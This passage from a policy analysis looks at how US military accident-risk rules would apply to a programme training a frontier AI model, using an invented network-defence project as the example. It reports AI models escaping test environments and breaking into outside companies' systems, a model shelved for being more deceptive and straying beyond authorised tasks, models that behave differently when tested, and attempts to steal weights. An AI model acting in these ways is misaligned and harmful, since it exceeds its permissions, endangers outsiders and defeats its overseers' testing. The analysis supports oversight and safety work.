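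The September instruction could catch some of these cases because it covers the risk of each use. But it does not settle whether a general chatbot is one capability, with a single assessment for everyone, or hundreds. Assessing every question people might ask is impossible. The department could instead list the uses most likely to kill people, such as bridge weight limits, drug doses, aircraft repairs and target selection, and give each a named owner who must follow the accident-risk process. For bridges, the owner could have the chatbot take the limit from a checked database instead of generating it. Some officers would still ask an unapproved tool when their bridge was not in the database, so the owner would also need to know how often that happened.

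## A defence programme that trains frontier AI: the rules applied

A department that buys a finished model leaves most of the dangers of building it to the seller. If the US military trained a frontier model itself, people could be exposed to harm months before any soldier used it. The existing rules on accident risk would still apply, but they are poorly suited to this kind of programme.

### Buying models, and proposals to build one

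The Department of War has not announced a programme to train frontier AI and mainly buys its models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, pointed out that Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the technology, according to George Washington University. In August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Some suppliers offer open models, which the military can inspect and modify for its own purposes (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*). Modifying a model can involve further training, so buying and building can overlap.

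The best-known proposal for a government-led project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its 2024 annual report, the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The new programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The government would give AI and data centre companies multi-year contracts, and the defense secretary would give their supplies the highest national priority. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

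So far Congress has asked for planning. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must write policy on evaluating and adopting AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and on reducing its risks. It must also study how people could override such systems, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

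The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found in *The NDAA* that there was no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and only required it to meet once every three months, so it may meet only a few times before it reports.

The department has also asked for computers on which it could train a model, though it could instead use them only to run models bought from companies. Its fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts the request for government-owned AI infrastructure at $46 billion. The administration hoped to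 get that money through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In December the White House budget director acknowledged that this route was probably closed, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*.

### An invented training programme

The following example, including the four difficulties, is the author's analysis and not official guidance. Suppose the department sets up an acquisition programme to train a frontier model that finds and repairs weaknesses in military networks. The programme has $12 billion and 30 months, follows DoDI 5000.88, and cites MIL-STD-882E in its contracts.

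Its programme risks are familiar. The chips may arrive late, the data centre may cost too much, or the model may find fewer weaknesses than required. These all go on the programme grid.

For accident risk, engineers start with a hazard. A model that can repair networks can also break into them, and it may act outside the network where it is supposed to work. The causal factor might be an unnoticed internet connection. The mishap might be that the model disables a hospital's computers after breaking into them and a patient dies, which makes the severity catastrophic.

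A model that runs for hours without stopping for human approval belongs in one of the safety standard's two most autonomous software categories, even if a monitor can cut it off. Because the model could kill someone, the programme would have to analyse its code, which engineers cannot do properly for a trained model. Leaving that analysis incomplete makes the risk high, so the component acquisition executive or the defense acquisition executive would have to accept the risk, with the user representative's agreement, before anyone was exposed to it.

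That would happen more than once, because the model and its surroundings change:

| Event | What the model can reach | What the official would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Early training on stored text | Nothing outside the data centre | Very little, if the isolation works |
| Later training, in which the model practises tasks with software tools | Practice machines | The risk that a practice machine has a route to the internet |
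| Security tests against dummy targets | A test network | The risk that the model attacks a real target |
| Trial with 200 network engineers | Some military networks | The risk that the model damages a network people depend on |
| Full service | Military networks worldwide | The same risk, on many more networks |

The hazard also belongs on the programme grid. If the model breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the department may stop all testing for three months, and the programme may miss a baseline deadline as a result. The rating on this grid would measure that delay, not the danger to patients.

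### One death or a million

Putting every fatal accident in one severity category loses some information about how severe an engine fire could be. For a frontier model, it could lose nearly all of that information, since some researchers think advanced AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

Suppose the programme has two hazards. One is faulty cooling equipment with a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing a technician. The other is a 1-in-2-million chance that the model helps cause a disaster that kills two million people. The cooling hazard is a serious risk, so an official at programme executive officer level must accept it. If engineers rate the disaster on the ordinary probability scale, it counts as improbable and is therefore a medium risk, which the programme manager can accept alone. Yet the expected number of deaths from the disaster is one, which is 2,000 times the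 0.0005 expected from the cooling equipment.

The software tables do not help, because they use the same severity categories. Under them, the risk of the disaster would probably go to a more senior official, but only because the analysis is unfinished. A programme that completed the analysis would lose that protection.

A military department could approve a new category for disasters that kill, for example, 1,000 people or more. It would also need new probability levels, because the current scale groups together all probabilities below one in a million. The disaster would have the same expected deaths as the cooling hazard only if its probability were one in four billion. The department would then have to decide who could accept such a risk. Under the present rules, the highest authority is a senior acquisition official, who seems unsuited to decide whether to expose a country's population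 to it.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Nobody has a record of AI disasters from which to calculate a rate, and informed people disagree widely about the probability. In September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", while President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An engineer who put the chance of such a disaster at 1 percent would rate the risk high, but one who agreed with Trump would rate it medium at most.

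Engineers could estimate the chance of smaller accidents somewhat better by splitting each accident into steps. Suppose the model gets out of the test network in one test series in 1,000, one escape in 50 reaches a system on which lives depend, and one in 25 of those kills someone. The chance of a death is then 0.8 in a million per series, which counts as improbable, so the risk is medium. If one escape in ten reached such a system, the chance would be four in a million and the risk would be serious.

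Only the first figure, the rate of escapes, could come from experience, and that experience would be with earlier models. A model that is better at hacking might escape more often and get further. A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a good test record is less reassuring for a model than for a fuel pump. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which figure matters and where a safeguard would help, but it is poor evidence that a risk is low enough for the programme manager to accept alone.

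### Nobody speaks for outsiders

In the invented programme, the user representative might come from US Cyber Command, but the patient in the hospital belongs to no command and so has no representative. Patriot had a similar gap, but its victims served in allied or sister forces that could complain through military channels.

Cyber Command also has a reason to agree, since it gets a better model while outsiders bear part of the risk. The obvious remedy is to require agreement from an official outside the department who is responsible for protecting civilian networks. That official would need a security clearance, technical staff and the right to refuse. Refusals would delay the programme, sometimes with no safety benefit.

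The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would give the commerce secretary a related power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it in November. Such a law might let a commerce official stop a contractor, but stopping a classified military project would be much harder.

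### When testing is the exposure

Unlike an aircraft that exists only as a drawing, a model can cause harm while it is still being developed. Developers often give it tools and a network connection during training and testing, and it can act on the outside world as soon as it has them.

In 2026 this happened at several companies. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the causes. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

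Agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. Hundreds of the agents worked together over the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Meta confirmed an intrusion by one of its models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed other intrusions by Gemini, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

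These incidents are good evidence that a programme can put outsiders at risk before it releases anything. They are little help in estimating the chance of a death, because there is no public sign that anyone was hurt.

Under the 2007 rule, an official would have to accept the risk before each such test. An official who believed the network was isolated would probably have signed, and the models would still have been connected to the internet. But the safety standard also requires engineers to check that a safeguard is in place and works. Before signing, the official can ask for proof, such as a record of a failed attempt to reach an outside address. SUBSAFE requires this kind of evidence before a submarine sails.

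The standard's ranking of fixes is also useful here. An instruction to attack only dummy targets is the weakest kind of fix. Removing every physical connection between the test network and the internet is a design change, and it works even if the model misunderstands its situation.

A senior official could not sign a separate risk acceptance for each of the thousands of tests that developers run. One acceptance could cover a series of tests with the same model, tools and network, and the programme would need a new one when any of these changed. The model changes continually during training, so the programme would have to decide when to count it as a new configuration, perhaps whenever its score on a hacking test rose by a set amount. The official might then have a dozen decisions to make a year, which is manageable.

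Newer rules mostly apply after development and testing. The 2026 authorisation act requires the department to assess its major AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues note that this excludes systems with fewer than 500 users and those still in research or testing. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require very senior approval for some military uses of AI, but it excludes testing and training "in a controlled environment". The 2026 incidents happened because developers wrongly thought their environments were controlled. One House member has pushed for rules on containing models during development, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

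### How companies stop a release

AI companies have their own rules under which a safety finding can stop a schedule. One is a release threshold, a level of dangerous ability beyond which the company must have certain safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. A model that reaches the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "critical" level also needs them during development.

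OpenAI's approach avoids two of the difficulties with the military rules. It focuses on harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a disaster does not share a category with a single accident. Its thresholds also depend on what a model can do, which testers can at least partly measure, rather than on the probability of an accident. The thresholds are less useful to outsiders, because the company sets them, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

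Such standards can still delay a company's releases. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

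Under the military rules, a senior official could have accepted the same findings and gone ahead. The manager of a defence programme would also have had to report a missed baseline deadline, while OpenAI could change its own date. But a defence programme, unlike a company, has to name the person who accepts a risk. Stopping a release also does not prevent harm during testing, which is when the summer's intrusions occurred.

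The White House has asked AI companies for more outside checking. On 29 September 2026 it presented an accord with the industry, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called its standards "morally binding".

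On 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and set a deadline a month later for minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

An outside audit would add an independent check of the safety ratings, which DoDI 5000.88 does not require. Its value depends on what the auditor may see and whether a bad report can stop anything. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser who did not do the checking. The accord binds companies, so it would not cover a programme run by the department, except perhaps where a signatory did the training. Michael, whose office would have a large part in any such programme, helps lead the task force that follows up the accord.

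### The proposed incident reporting programme

The House version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 includes a proposed Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents. Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), notes that the federal government has no comprehensive programme of this kind.

The proposal suits a training programme better than most of the newer rules do, because it covers development and testing. It also covers near misses, in which a system's behaviour could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have one official collect the reports, sort them by whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response, and look for patterns. After the most serious incidents, the department would have to write a plan to correct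 the problem and confirm that the fixes were in place before "continued operational use". A model still in training has no operational use, so the developers could apparently resume testing before anyone had confirmed the fix.

People who report in good faith would have some protection from retaliation. Wiley warns contractors that this protection is narrow, and expects some of them to hesitate before showing the government unfinished models. That would be a loss, because the department knows least about unfinished models. Gillibrand's bill would instead put the duty to report into contracts. Companies would have 72 hours to report that a model had tried to steal its own weights, and seven days to report other worrying behaviour, including unauthorised autonomous action.

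Neither proposal was law on 4 December 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a vote to begin debate in the Senate had failed the week before, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the Senate majority leader began moving a larger package on 3 December that might include the defence bill. The parties were still negotiating. Basumallik and colleagues found incident reporting in both chambers' drafts in July, which makes it more likely to survive.

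### Whether fixed limits are premature

The rules for nuclear weapons use fixed numerical limits to deal with very severe accidents, and a training programme could try the same. The objection is that nobody can yet measure what the limit should apply to. A limit on a poor measure could stop a harmless model and let a dangerous one through, and developers would learn to score well on that measure.

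A November 2026 proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, ran into this problem. They suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit should require adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He offered to collaborate, so he objected more to the measure than to the idea of limits.

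The objection is strong against a numerical limit on a model's ability, and stronger against a limit such as one disaster in four billion. It is much weaker against limits on how a programme tests. Engineers can, for example, check whether a test network is connected to the internet without measuring a model's intelligence. The department could forbid security tests on any connected network unless someone who does not work for the programme manager grants a waiver. Some useful tests do need the internet, and an official would review those before they began.
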